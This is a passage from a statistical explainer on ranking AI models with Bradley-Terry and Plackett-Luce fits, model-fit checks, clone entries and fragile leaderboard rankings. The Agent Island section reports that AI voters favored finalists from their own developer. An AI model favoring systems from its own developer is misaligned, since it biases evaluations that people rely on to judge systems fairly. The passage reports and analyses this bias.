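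Counting only the questions that separate two systems, A beats B by 3 to 2 and C by 6 to 2, and B beats C by 3 to 0. A wins both of its matches, yet the Bradley-Terry fit puts B first, because C beats A twice and never beats B. Here are the worths, together with those from the exact Plackett-Luce probability for tied groups:

| System | Right answers | Bradley-Terry, ties dropped | Exact Plackett-Luce |
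|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 0.444 | 0.44 |
| B | 5 | 0.457 | 0.43 |
| C | 2 | 0.099 | 0.13 |

Bradley-Terry puts B about 5 rating points ahead of A, while the exact fit puts A about 4 points ahead of B. Eight questions are too few to establish such small gaps, but more data of the same kind would not remove the disagreement. Repeating the eight questions a thousand times multiplies every win count by a thousand and leaves the fitted worths unchanged. Hariri and colleagues also checked every possible benchmark of up to seven questions for three systems and found no such disagreement.

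Ghosh and colleagues mention this weakness in general terms and cite a proof that models of this family can produce rankings that contradict majority verdicts, even when those verdicts are consistent with each other.

Counting each tie as half a win prevents the disagreement whenever every system answers every question. On n questions, A's score against B is then

n/2 + (A's right answers − B's right answers)/2.

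On a complete right-or-wrong benchmark, every pair of systems now has the same number of comparisons, so Bradley-Terry orders the systems by total score, and therefore by accuracy. The Davidson tie model gives the same order for the same reason. The ordinary Rasch fit does too, because it makes each system's predicted number of right answers equal to its actual number.

### Seventy-two methods on four mathematics contests

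Hariri and colleagues compared 72 ranking methods, including voting rules, Elo, Bradley-Terry, Rasch and the program labelled Plackett-Luce, on real answers from 20 reasoning models. The models answered four sets of 30 contest questions, one each from the 2024 and 2025 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), the 2025 Harvard-MIT Mathematics Tournament (HMMT) and the 2025 Brown University Math Olympiad (BrUMO). Each model answered every question 80 times, for 192,000 answers in all.

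The reference ranking sorted the models by accuracy over all 80 runs. The other 71 methods produced similar rankings, with an average Kendall's tau of 0.93 to 0.95 depending on the contest. Twenty models form 190 pairs, so a tau of 0.94 means that about six pairs are in the opposite order. Between 19 and 34 methods matched the accuracy ranking exactly. The lowest tau values, 0.68 to 0.79, came mostly from voting rules and methods that give extra weight to hard questions.

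The program labelled Plackett-Luce matched the accuracy order exactly on only one contest. It stayed at 0.85 or above on the others. Hariri and colleagues also report how well each method agreed, on average, with all the other methods:

| Contest | Accuracy | "Plackett-Luce" | Same order as accuracy? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 0.941 | 0.940 | No |
| AIME 2025 | 0.934 | 0.916 | No |
| HMMT 2025 | 0.950 | 0.950 | Yes |
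| BrUMO 2025 | 0.954 | 0.938 | No |

Bradley-Terry and "Plackett-Luce" had the same figures on all four contests, as expected of two programs that fit the same model. The Rasch and Davidson fits gave the same order as accuracy on every contest, which the argument about right answers guarantees.

The number of answers per question mattered more than the ranking method. When Hariri and colleagues kept only one answer per question, the best method's ranking on each contest had a tau of 0.78 to 0.86 with the ranking from all 80 runs. On all 120 questions from the four contests, the best tau was 0.865, which plain accuracy and 20 other methods reached. Rerunning a contest therefore tends to change the ranking more than switching from accuracy to another reasonable method.

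Another formula treats each system that solved a question as the winner of a choice between itself and all the systems that failed. This is closer to the Plackett-Luce model than splitting the results into pairs, since it is exact when only one system solves the question. On the 120 questions with one answer each, it reached only 0.806.

With 80 runs per question, an evaluator can also rank the systems on each question by how many runs they solve it in. If A solves it in 70 runs, B in 55 and C in 12, the ranking is A, B, C. Hariri and colleagues did this for their voting rules, though not for Plackett-Luce. Ranking this way removes most of the ties but gives a one-run lead the same weight as a 50-run lead.

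### Merging many benchmarks: ONEBench

Ghosh and colleagues built ONEBench to combine results that have no common scale. Its language part covers the Open LLM Leaderboard, Stanford's HELM benchmark and 51,000 votes from Chatbot Arena. Its vision part uses similar sources for systems that answer questions about images. Some sources mark answers right or wrong, some score the overlap between an answer and a reference text, and others record only which of two answers a judge preferred. Converting all these results into rankings lets a single Plackett-Luce fit use them together.

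They tested the fit on four existing leaderboards, with the average score as the reference. Where the scores had different ranges, they first rescaled them to run from 0 to 1. Here is each method's Kendall's tau with that reference:

| Leaderboard | Elo | Bradley-Terry (LMArena's method) | "Plackett-Luce" | Borda count | Dowdall system |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HELM | 0.35 | 0.85 | 0.88 | 0.81 | 0.83 |
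| Open LLM Leaderboard | 0.21 | 0.97 | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.99 |
| VHELM (vision) | 0.63 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.35 | 0.21 |
| LMMs-Eval (vision) | 0.33 | 0.42 | 0.64 | 0.08 | 0.18 |

The Borda count gives a system one point for each system it finishes above. The Dowdall system gives 1 point for first place, 1/2 for second, 1/3 for third and so on. Both did badly on the two vision leaderboards, which have more varied measures and more gaps.

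Ghosh and colleagues attribute the advantage of their method to avoiding the assumptions behind Elo, but that can't be the whole explanation, because Elo ratings, Bradley-Terry and the pairwise variant of Plackett-Luce all use the same formula for the probability of a win. Maximum-likelihood fits of this formula to the same pairs, with the same weights, give the same answer. The differences in the third and fourth columns must come from something else, such as the choice of pairs, the treatment of ties or the settings of the programs. Elo ratings also depend on the order of the results.

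A tau of 0.64 is also hard to interpret. LMMs-Eval covers 14 systems, so the fit orders about 16 of the 91 pairs differently from the average score, and either could be wrong about those pairs. Ghosh and colleagues call their reference suboptimal and say that real data offer no other. This kind of test can show that the worths reproduce the average, but not that they improve on it.

#### Removing most of the data

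Ghosh and colleagues then deleted results at random, either for whole questions or for individual systems on individual questions. Either way, agreement with the full average stayed stable until about 95% of the data were gone. They conclude that an evaluator could cut costs by a factor of up to 20.

A repeat of the second test used simulated scores for 100 systems whose true order was known. Tau was 0.99 with half of the results missing, 0.97 with 90% missing, 0.95 with 95% missing and 0.89 with 99% missing. Tau for the Bradley-Terry comparison method fell from 0.92 to 0.83 over the same range.

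Both tests were easier than ranking systems in practice. The simulated scores were log-worths plus Gumbel noise, which is how the Plackett-Luce model generates rankings, so the simulation could not test what happens when the model is wrong. Each simulated system was also about 17 rating points stronger than the next, whereas the top fifteen models on Arena's list all fall within 34 points. Real results are also rarely missing at random. New systems tend not to be tested on old benchmarks, and expensive systems tend not to be tested on long ones.

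#### Rankings by topic

Because ONEBench keeps every question separate, a user can ask for a ranking on one topic, such as vaccines or Python code. The program retrieves the questions closest to the topic and fits worths to those alone. Ghosh and colleagues compared these topic rankings with the overall ranking, and used random sets of the same size to show how much difference chance alone would make:

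| Questions | Tau for random questions | Tau for questions on one topic |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.78 | 0.68 |
| 1,000 | 0.93 | 0.83 |
| 10,000 | 0.98 | 0.91 |

The topic rankings differ from the overall ranking by more than chance would explain, so the systems have different strengths. But a ranking from 100 questions on a topic deserves caution, because most of its distance from the overall ranking would appear even if the questions had nothing to do with the topic, as the first row shows.

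### Datasets as voters: recommender systems

Grishina and colleagues ranked 14 recommendation algorithms, which predict what a user will click on or buy next, across 89 datasets. They sorted the algorithms on each dataset by a standard score for the top ten recommendations, which gave full rankings. They fitted the Plackett-Luce model to these rankings and the Bradley-Terry model to the same rankings split into pairs.

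To judge the results, they took every group of three algorithms on every dataset and checked whether the dataset put the three in the same order as the overall ranking. A random ranking would match one time in six. These are the shares that matched, without allowing for ties, and the average tau between the overall ranking and those of the single datasets:

| Overall ranking from | All datasets | Long user histories | Sparse datasets | Average tau, all datasets |
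|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean score | 48.8% | 43.3% | 49.5% | 0.542 |
| Sum of scores | 48.4% | 44.5% | 45.8% | 0.541 |
| Bradley-Terry | 51.0% | 47.1% | 50.5% | 0.567 |
| Plackett-Luce | 50.3% | 45.0% | 48.6% | 0.558 |

Bradley-Terry did slightly better than the other methods throughout. Its tau was 0.025 higher than the mean score's, which is about one more pair in the right order out of 91. Plackett-Luce did slightly worse than Bradley-Terry throughout, and also worse than the mean score on sparse datasets.

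The test also favors methods based on ranks, because it measures agreement with the order on each dataset, which is what the two models fit. The mean score also depends on the size of the gaps between scores, so an evaluator who cares more about avoiding a very bad choice than about winning on many datasets could reasonably prefer the mean.

Missing results probably explain part of the difference. The mean and the sum of the scores would rank the algorithms identically if every algorithm had a result on every dataset, but the first two rows differ, so some results were missing. Grishina and colleagues report that the Bradley-Terry ranking was much more stable than rankings by the mean or the sum when data were incomplete.

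### Ranking from a small subset of questions

Bowyer, Locatelli and Cao (2026), in *Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression*, also try to evaluate systems on fewer questions, typically 5% or 10% of a benchmark. The simplest method they test picks the questions at random and averages each system's scores on them. Every system answers the same questions, so the averages are directly comparable, and fitted worths would have no missing results to correct for.

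Their own method starts from the full results of a few dozen earlier systems. It picks questions whose results correlate with the total score and avoids questions that duplicate one another. A regression then predicts a new system's full score from its answers to the chosen questions. On data from the Open LLM Leaderboard and HELM, this method gave smaller errors and better rankings than the alternatives, except when there were very few earlier systems.

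The twentyfold saving in ONEBench may have little to do with the choice of statistical model. A random twentieth of a large benchmark often preserves the order of the systems, whether they are ranked by average score or by fitted worths, because the full benchmark is larger than necessary to rank them.

### When worths help and when an average is enough

The clearest case for worths is a table with gaps that are not random. Suppose there are two benchmarks of 100 questions, one easy and one hard. A takes both, B takes only the hard one and C takes only the easy one:

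| System | Easy benchmark | Hard benchmark | Average of available scores | Fitted rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 40% | 65% | 1,191 |
| B | – | 50% | 50% | 1,280 |
| C | 80% | – | 80% | 1,000 |

The average scores rank the systems C, A, B, but A beat C on the easy benchmark and B beat A on the hard one. Suppose B solved 25 hard questions that A missed, and A solved 15 that B missed. On the easy benchmark, suppose A solved 15 questions that C missed, and C solved 5 that A missed. The odds are then 5 to 3 for B over A and 3 to 1 for A over C. Under the Plackett-Luce model, these multiply to give odds of 5 to 1 for B over C. The fitted order is therefore B, A, C, the reverse of the order by average score.

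B and C share no questions, so comparing systems only on shared questions would not solve the problem. The fit links B and C through A, which assumes that B's advantage over A on hard questions would carry over to easy ones. This could be wrong if B specializes in hard questions. Running B on the easy benchmark, or on a random sample of it, would test the assumption.

The other good reason to use rankings is that benchmark results can be on incomparable scales. An average can't combine accuracy on a mathematics test with votes between two answers, because a vote doesn't give either system its own score. Ranking systems within each question or dataset also avoids the rescaling problem described earlier, but the evaluator still has to decide how much weight to give each one.

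If every system has answered every question and all the scores share one scale, the average score is the better default. For right-or-wrong questions, it gives the same order as the Rasch model and as Bradley-Terry with ties counted as half wins, and it is also the fraction of questions each system gets right.

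## Checking whether the model fits, and what to do if it does not

Software will estimate worths and standard errors from almost any connected set of results, whether or not the Plackett-Luce model describes the data. The standard errors measure only sampling variation, so testing the model's fit requires separate checks. Most of these need only the results the evaluator already has.

A good first step is to compare predicted with observed places. With worths 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 for A, B and C, the model predicts that C comes first on 20% of questions, second on 29% and last on 51%. Suppose that over 1,000 questions C comes first 300 times, second 100 times and last 600 times. C's average place is 2.30 and the model predicts 2.31, so comparing only the averages would miss that C usually comes first or last and seldom second. Johnson and colleagues calculate the difference between predicted and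 observed results for every item and every place and draw the differences as a heat map, where dark cells mark the misfit.

The same comparison works for pairs. For each pair of items, *Bayesian mixture of Plackett-Luce models for partially ranked data* (2015) counts how often each one finished above the other and compares these counts with those in data simulated from the fitted model. The p-value should be near 0.5 if the model is right, and a small one indicates a poor fit.

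Passing such a test on a small data set is weak evidence that the model fits. In *Algorithms and diagnostics for the analysis of preference rankings* (2018), a test of the extended Plackett-Luce model rejected it only 60% of the time when the data were rankings of five items that came from a different model. The test still cast doubt on both the ordinary and the extended model for 130 students' rankings of seven sports.

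### First places against full rankings

Under the model, the same worths apply at every stage of a ranking, so worths estimated from first places alone should differ only by chance from worths estimated from whole rankings.

In PRISM-X, where people ranked four chatbots after talking to all of them, they don't quite agree. Kirk and colleagues ran both analyses and report that they lead to substantively identical conclusions. That is true of the order of the systems, but the gaps differ. These are the odds of each system against the base system, collected from several tables in the paper's appendix:

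| System | First places | Full rankings | First places, error-free trials | Full rankings, error-free trials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned, with personal adjustment | 1.70 | 1.40 | 1.66 | 1.41 |
| Fine-tuned on pooled ratings | 1.60 | 1.30 | 1.58 | 1.36 |
| Prompting | 0.80 | 0.77 | 0.81 | 0.77 |

The last column comes from dividing the published worths. On the error-free trials, the gap between the two estimates is roughly three standard errors for each fine-tuned system. Kirk and colleagues do not point out this gap, so the interpretation here is inferred from their tables.

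The gap persists on trials without server faults, so different handling of those faults can't fully explain it. People may instead have picked their favorite carefully and ordered the rest in a hurry. That would pull the combined odds toward 1, as happened for the two fine-tuned systems, but the odds for prompting are slightly further from 1 in the full rankings.

A third possibility is that the base system was a safe second choice. The first-place odds imply that it came first in 19.8% of the error-free trials, below the 22% predicted from its worth. A system that few people love and few dislike could produce that pattern, as could a mixture of people with different tastes. Kirk and colleagues released the rankings, so anyone can fit each stage separately and see where the odds change.

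The remedy for such a gap depends on the purpose of the ranking. If readers will use it to pick one system, worths estimated from first places are more directly relevant, though their standard errors in PRISM-X are about 50% larger. If the whole order matters, the evaluator can raise the worths to a power γ at the later stages, as one would for a less sensitive judge. With γ = 0.6, odds of 5 to 3 at the first stage become 1.36 to 1 after it.

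The paper also reports odds of 1.46 and 1.31 for the fine-tuned systems, based on choices people made after seeing only the opening answers. These odds measure a different judgement, so they can't be used to test whether the model fits.

### Top-down or bottom-up on held-out lists

The direct way to choose between the two models is to see which predicts new rankings better:

1. Split the lists into ten parts, keeping all the lists from one rater together.
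2. Fit both models to nine parts, and calculate the log-probability that each gives to every list in the tenth.
3. Repeat until every part has been the tenth, then divide the average difference by its standard error, calculated by rater.

A difference of more than two or three standard errors is a good reason to switch. If the difference is smaller, the evaluator can keep the top-down model, since both models make the same predictions for pairs.

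The PRISM-X worths show why comparing the two models requires the lists themselves. If the bottom-up model held with those worths, the odds of first place relative to the base system would be 1.62 and 1.55 for the two fine-tuned systems and 0.66 for prompting. The observed odds are 1.66, 1.58 and 0.81, so the bottom-up model is close for the fine-tuned systems but too low for prompting. Over all four systems' shares of first places, the two models miss by almost the same amount, about 0.002 nats per list. First places therefore don't show which model fits better, and the comparison would have to use the later places.

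It also helps to include a model that gives every order the same probability. For four systems, its log-probability is −ln 24, or −3.18 nats per list. If the PRISM-X worths were exactly right, they would improve on that by only about 0.075 nats, making the average list about 8% more probable. So worths that describe the population well can still be nearly useless for predicting one person's ranking.

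### Near-duplicates and other company

The choice axiom requires the odds of A over B to stay the same whatever else is on offer. Near-duplicates are the classic way to break it. Suppose a developer adds A2, a copy of A with trivial changes, to a list with A, B and C. The chances of being picked as best are then:

| | A | A2 | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plackett-Luce prediction | 33% | 33% | 20% | 13% |
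| Judges who see A and A2 as the same answer | 25% | 25% | 30% | 20% |

In the second row, B gets more first places than A. A model fitted to the top choices from such lists would rate B 32 points above A, although A beats B in 62.5% of direct votes and should be 89 points ahead. Comparing the odds of A over B in lists with and without A2 can detect this problem. Never showing two versions of one system in the same list prevents it.

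Pairwise votes avoid that problem, but copies can still change which model ranks first. Suppose 60% of people prefer A to B, and a developer adds B2, a slightly worse copy of B. The same 60% prefer A to B2, and everyone prefers B to B2. If every pair gets 100 votes, A wins 60 + 60 = 120 and B wins 40 + 100 = 140. The Bradley-Terry model ranks by total wins when all pairs get equal numbers of votes, so B moves into first place, though most people still prefer A. Any copy that loses to B more than 80% of the time has this effect.

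The model is wrong in that example, but Hays, Li and colleagues (2026) prove in *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas* that copies can help a developer even when the Bradley-Terry model is exactly right. Each copy is rated from its own votes, so the ratings have different random errors, and the developer benefits from the highest one. With two identical systems, the higher rating is on average 0.56 standard errors above the true rating, or about 3 points for a newcomer with 5,000 votes. This advantage disappears as votes accumulate, but the distortion from B2 remains.

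As a remedy, Hays and colleagues ask each developer to rank its own systems. If the fitted ratings contradict that ranking, all the systems involved get the lowest of their ratings. Suppose a developer enters two copies of a system and ranks the first above the second, but the first is rated 1,510 and the second 1,520. Both are then listed at 1,510, so the developer gains nothing from the extra copy. Hays and colleagues also prove a limit on how much a developer can gain by doing anything other than entering each system once. This limit shrinks with the square root of the number of votes per pair.

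Voting theorists call immunity to copies *independence of clones*. *Re-evaluating Open-ended Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) argues that a leaderboard open to anyone's prompts also needs immunity to repeated prompts, which voting theory does not offer because it counts every vote. *Leaderboard Hacking* (2026) proposes a variant of Bradley-Terry that gives clusters of similar prompts and answers diminishing influence.

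#### Voters from the same developer

In Agent Island, a system's result also depends on which developers the other players come from. In games whose two finalists came from different developers, Murphy found that a voter was 8.3 percentage points more likely to support a finalist from its own developer than voters from other developers were (95% interval 4.7 to 11.8). The effect was 15.7 points for OpenAI finalists, 10.4 for Google, 7.5 for xAI and 3.7 for Anthropic, though only the OpenAI figure is clearly different from zero on its own. Players' names were hidden, so voters may have been responding to a familiar style.

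Murphy writes that these results call the scoring model into question, because the fit gives each system the same worth regardless of which other systems are playing. The effect can be large. For example, if five independent voters judge two evenly matched finalists, and two of the voters come from one finalist's developer and are each 15.7 percentage points more likely to support it, that finalist wins 62% of the time instead of 50%. That equals a lead of about 83 rating points, roughly six times the gap between second and third place in the published ranking. OpenAI had 11 of the 49 systems, including the top four, so its finalists probably had voters from their own developer more often than most finalists did.

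To account for players that share a developer, the evaluator can either include a term for a shared developer when fitting the final votes, or draw the players so that no two in a game come from the same developer. The second method is cleaner, but it limits how often systems from a developer with many entries can play.

### One electorate or several

A single set of worths assumes that raters differ only by chance. Haghtalab, Procaccia and colleagues (2026), in *Pluralistic Leaderboards*, give an example in which this assumption fails and pairwise votes can't reveal it. Six systems, A to F, compete before two very different electorates. In the first, 60% of people rank them A, B, C, D, E, F and the other 40% rank them in exactly the reverse order. The second has ten groups of equal size, each with its own ranking:

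| | First electorate | Second electorate |
|---|---|---|
| Any system against one later in the alphabet | wins 60% | wins 60% |
| First places | A 60%, F 40% | A 50%, B 30%, C 20% |
| Place of F | first for 40%, last for 60% | fourth for everyone |
| People whose favorite is A, B or C | 60% | 100% |

The Bradley-Terry fit is the same for both electorates and ranks the systems from A to F, about 23 points apart. If people try only the top three, this ranking works perfectly in the second electorate. In the first, 40% of people would try the three systems they like least and miss their favorite.

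Haghtalab and colleagues use a standard from voting theory called *local stability*. A ranking is locally stable if, for every k, at most 1/k of the people prefer any given system outside the top k to every system in the top k. In the first electorate, 40% of people prefer F to all of the top three systems, A, B and C. That is more than one third, so the ranking is not locally stable.

They also tested the standard on data from Arena. They took the 20 leading models, treated each of the 20 largest prompt categories as a group of users, and simulated rankings around each group's Bradley-Terry order. When users within a group agreed closely, the overall Bradley-Terry ranking violated local stability for the top four and the top five. When users within each group varied a lot, the ranking passed, because there was no large bloc to leave unrepresented. Since the users were simulated, the result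 shows that violations are plausible on Arena's mix of prompts, but their real frequency is unknown.

Their alternative algorithms kept the ranking stable in all these simulations. The algorithms must choose which systems each person compares and collect several votes from that person, so they don't work on existing votes.

#### How to notice several groups

In this example, the Bradley-Terry fit to pairwise votes predicts that A beats B 53% of the time and F 66% of the time, but both true figures are 60%. Comparing observed and predicted win rates for every pair would reveal the misfit, but identifying which electorate caused it would take full rankings or several votes from each person.

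With full rankings, the condition of Bamber and colleagues gives a simple test. Under the model, A finishes above B equally often whether or not C comes first. If A beats B in 62% of all lists but only 40% of those where C comes first, the people who favor C probably also favor B. The test must condition on the top places, not the bottom ones, because the top-down model itself predicts that A's odds of beating B change when C comes last.

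#### Separate fits, trees and mixtures

If the evaluator knows which group each vote belongs to, for instance from the language of the prompt, the simplest remedy is to fit the model to each group separately and publish the rankings side by side. The estimates are less precise, since a group with half of the votes has standard errors about 40% larger than a fit to all the votes would give.

A *Plackett-Luce tree*, available in Turner and colleagues' package, can choose among several candidate groupings. The program fits one set of worths to all the rankings and tests whether the worths change with any recorded characteristic, such as the language of the prompt or the age of the rater. It splits the rankings where the change is strongest, then repeats the process within each part until no clear differences remain. This produces readable rules, such as using one ranking for coding prompts and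 another for everything else.

If nobody recorded the relevant characteristic, a *mixture model* can look for hidden groups. It assumes that each person belongs to one of a few groups with different worths, and finds them by alternating between two steps:

1. For each person, calculate the probability of belonging to each group under the current worths.
2. Refit each group's worths, weighting every person's rankings by the probability of belonging to that group.

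Suppose 60% of people are in group 1 and 40% in group 2, and someone's ranking has probability 0.30 under group 1's worths and 0.05 under group 2's. Multiplying each probability by the group's share gives 0.18 and 0.02, so this person belongs to group 1 with probability 0.18/(0.18 + 0.02) = 90%.

A mixture with more groups always fits the existing data at least as well, so the evaluator should choose the number of groups by how well each mixture predicts held-out lists. Unlike the log-likelihood of a single model, that of a mixture can have several peaks, so the program should start from several guesses. One pairwise vote per person is not enough to identify a mixture, as the two electorates show. Even with a correct mixture, the evaluator must decide how much each group should count in an overall ranking, or whether to publish an overall ranking at all.

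### Cycles

No set of worths can describe three systems if A usually beats B, B usually beats C, and C usually beats A. *Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation* (2025) mentions critics who say that pairwise comparisons often violate the transitivity that Elo ratings and the Bradley-Terry model require, but it gives no figures of its own.

A single circle in the data is weak evidence that the model does not fit. If three systems are equally good and each pair gets an odd number of votes, the majorities form a circle one time in four by chance. Twenty systems make 1,140 groups of three, so a leaderboard with many closely matched systems will contain many accidental circles.

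The size of the circle is a better guide. Under the model, the log-odds of A over B, B over C and C over A add up to zero. If the first-named system wins 60 of 100 votes in each pair, each log-odds is 0.405 and the total is 1.22, with a standard error of 0.35. The total is then 3.4 standard errors from zero, which is convincing evidence of misfit for three systems chosen in advance, but less so for the most extreme of the 1,140 groups of three among 20 systems. For a whole leaderboard, a single chi-squared test comparing observed with predicted wins for all pairs is better. With 20 systems and enough votes for every pair, the statistic should be around 171 if the model fits, which is the number of pairs (190) minus the 19 free worths.

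In the example, the fit gives A, B and C equal worths and predicts 50% for every match. A reader choosing between A and B would do better with the raw result, so the remedy for a real circle is to publish the table of win rates. Some extensions of Elo, such as mElo, add terms that describe circles. Mixing raters with different preferences can also produce a circle, so this is worth checking first. If a third of people rank the systems A, B, C, another third B, C, A and the rest C, A, B, then every majority is two to one, though no individual has circular preferences.

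### When a few votes decide the order

Even when the model fits well, removing a few votes can change the ranking. In *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) looked for the smallest set of votes whose removal changes the leader. Their program estimates how much each vote contributes to the gap between two systems, removes the votes that contribute most, and reports a change only if refitting the model confirms it. It can miss a smaller set that would also change the leader.

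| Data | Votes or games removed | Share of the data |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena, human votes | 2 of 57,477 | 0.003% |
| Basketball games (NBA) | 17 of 109,892 | 0.016% |
| Chatbot Arena, AI judge | 9 of 49,938 | 0.018% |
| Vision Arena | 28 of 29,845 | 0.09% |
| Webdev Arena | 18 of 10,501 | 0.17% |
| Search Arena | 61 of 24,469 | 0.25% |
| MT-bench, human votes | 92 of 3,355 | 2.7% |

Two preview versions of GPT-4 held the first two places on Chatbot Arena. The two votes that decided their order were losses by one of them to much weaker models, ranked 43rd and 45th. Such upsets have the most influence because a vote moves a rating in proportion to the difference between the actual and the predicted result. A loss predicted to be nearly impossible moves the rating almost twice as much as a loss to an equally rated model.

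In large data sets, removing a small percentage of the votes is normally enough to erase a lead. Suppose two systems meet 4,000 times and one leads by two standard errors. The score is then about 2,063 to 1,937, and removing 126 of the leader's wins, or 3% of the votes, produces a tie. With 400,000 votes, a lead of two standard errors is about 1,265 votes, or 0.3%. It is more informative to compare the number of removed votes with the square root of the total. On MT-bench, the 92 removed votes exceed 58, the square root of 3,355, so the lead is solid. On Chatbot Arena, the 2 removed votes are far below the square root of the total, 240, so the two leaders were practically tied, as a confidence interval for the gap would also show.

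Huang and colleagues suggest that MT-bench is more robust because experts judged its 80 carefully written questions. It also compares only six models, which probably leaves wider gaps between them. To make other rankings less fragile, they recommend asking voters how confident they are, removing prompts that don't distinguish between the models, and improving the quality of the votes.

Removing influential votes is not a remedy. OpenAI's GPT-5.1, acting as a judge, labeled both decisive votes on Chatbot Arena atypical, but an evaluator who deletes upsets after seeing the result will favor whichever system lost. Searching for influential votes is useful for finding votes to inspect and for deciding to report a tie.

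### Entrants chosen for their scores

Fitting the model does not account for how the systems on the list were chosen. If a developer tests many versions and publishes only the best-scoring one, that version's rating is too high on average, even if every vote is honest and the Plackett-Luce model is correct.

Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, found that a few large companies had done such testing on Chatbot Arena. In one month before the release of Llama 4, Meta tested 27 private versions. Most of the researchers worked at Cohere, which has its own models on the leaderboard, and they disclose this. They recommend publishing all scores, including those of private versions, and limiting each company to perhaps three private versions at a time.

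In its reply, Arena says that any company may test as many versions as Arena's system has room for. It estimates that picking the best of 50 versions, each tested with 3,000 votes, inflates the rating by about 11 points, and says that this fades to zero as new votes arrive. A rough calculation gives a similar figure. A rating based on 3,000 votes has a standard error of about 6 points, and the best of 50 identical systems is rated on average 2.25 standard errors too high, or about 14 points. Both figures are much smaller than the 100 points or more that Arena says the paper claimed, which Arena attributes to a simulation with an arbitrary spread.

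But 14 points also spans several places near the top of Arena's list. If 3,000 selected votes stay in the fit, about half of the error remains after 3,000 new votes and a quarter after 9,000. Arena planned to mark such scores provisional until 2,000 new votes had come in if a company had tested more than ten versions. Dropping the votes from before the release removes the error immediately but widens the intervals.

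The two sides also disagree about an experiment in which Singh and colleagues entered identical copies of a model. The copies scored 1,069 and 1,054, with intervals of roughly ±27 and ±20 points. The 15-point gap is less than one standard error, so it does not show that Arena rates identical models inconsistently, but a developer could still gain that much by keeping only the higher score.

Another worry is that companies train on votes and prompts from the site. Singh and colleagues estimate that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of all the data. In their experiment, raising the share of Arena data in a model's training from 0% to 70% lifted its win rate on a related test, ArenaHard, from 23.5% to 49.9%. Arena objects that this test has only 500 fixed questions and an AI judge, so the gain might not carry over to its own voters. Statistical checks on the votes can't settle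 this, because the Plackett-Luce model can still fit them well if a company has tuned its AI model to Arena's voters. The worth then measures success with those voters. A better test would be to compare the ranking with one from prompts that no developer has seen.

### Rival models

When a check fails and none of the remedies helps, the evaluator can use another model of rankings. They differ in what they take for granted:

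| Method | Main assumption | Main advantage | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plackett-Luce, top-down | Each place goes to an unplaced system in proportion to its worth | Simple formula, handles partial lists | Near-duplicates break it |
| Plackett-Luce, bottom-up | The same from last place upward, with reciprocal worths | Suits eliminations | Awkward for lists of the top few |
| Thurstone | Performance is skill plus normal noise | Can allow similar systems to have similar luck | No simple formula for a ranking |
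| Mallows | One central order, and departures from it become rarer the more pairs they reverse | Needs only an order and one number | No gaps between systems |
| Voting rules | None about how rankings arise | Clear fairness properties | No win probabilities |

For pairwise votes, Thurstone's model has little advantage over Bradley-Terry, because once the scales match, their win probabilities differ by at most about one percentage point. It is more useful for longer lists, where it can allow the noise of two systems to be correlated. If A and A2 always have the same noise, adding A2 takes first places from A but not from B, as happens when judges see A and A2 as the same answer. Estimating these correlations takes many more lists than estimating worths.

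In the Mallows model, the probability of a ranking is proportional to φ^d, where d is the number of pairs it puts in the opposite order from the central ranking and φ is a number between 0 and 1. With φ = 0.5 and the central order A, B, C, the ranking ABC has probability 0.38, ACB and BAC have 0.19 each, BCA and CAB have 0.10 each, and CBA has 0.05. A beats B two times in three, and B beats C equally often. Every pair of neighbors in the central order has the same win rate, so the model can't fit a leader far ahead of two closely matched followers. It suits an evaluator who wants only a consensus order. Researchers often use mixtures of Mallows models to simulate groups of voters, as Haghtalab and colleagues did.

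Voting rules make no assumptions about chance, but the evaluator must judge which rule to use. The Borda count favors systems that are broadly acceptable, and adding copies such as B2 can distort its results. Local stability protects large minorities. Because these rules give no probabilities, an evaluator can't compare them with the other models by the log-probability of held-out lists. The closest substitute is to count how many held-out pairs each method puts in the right order. This count ignores the size of the gaps and doesn't show whether a minority has lost its favorite.
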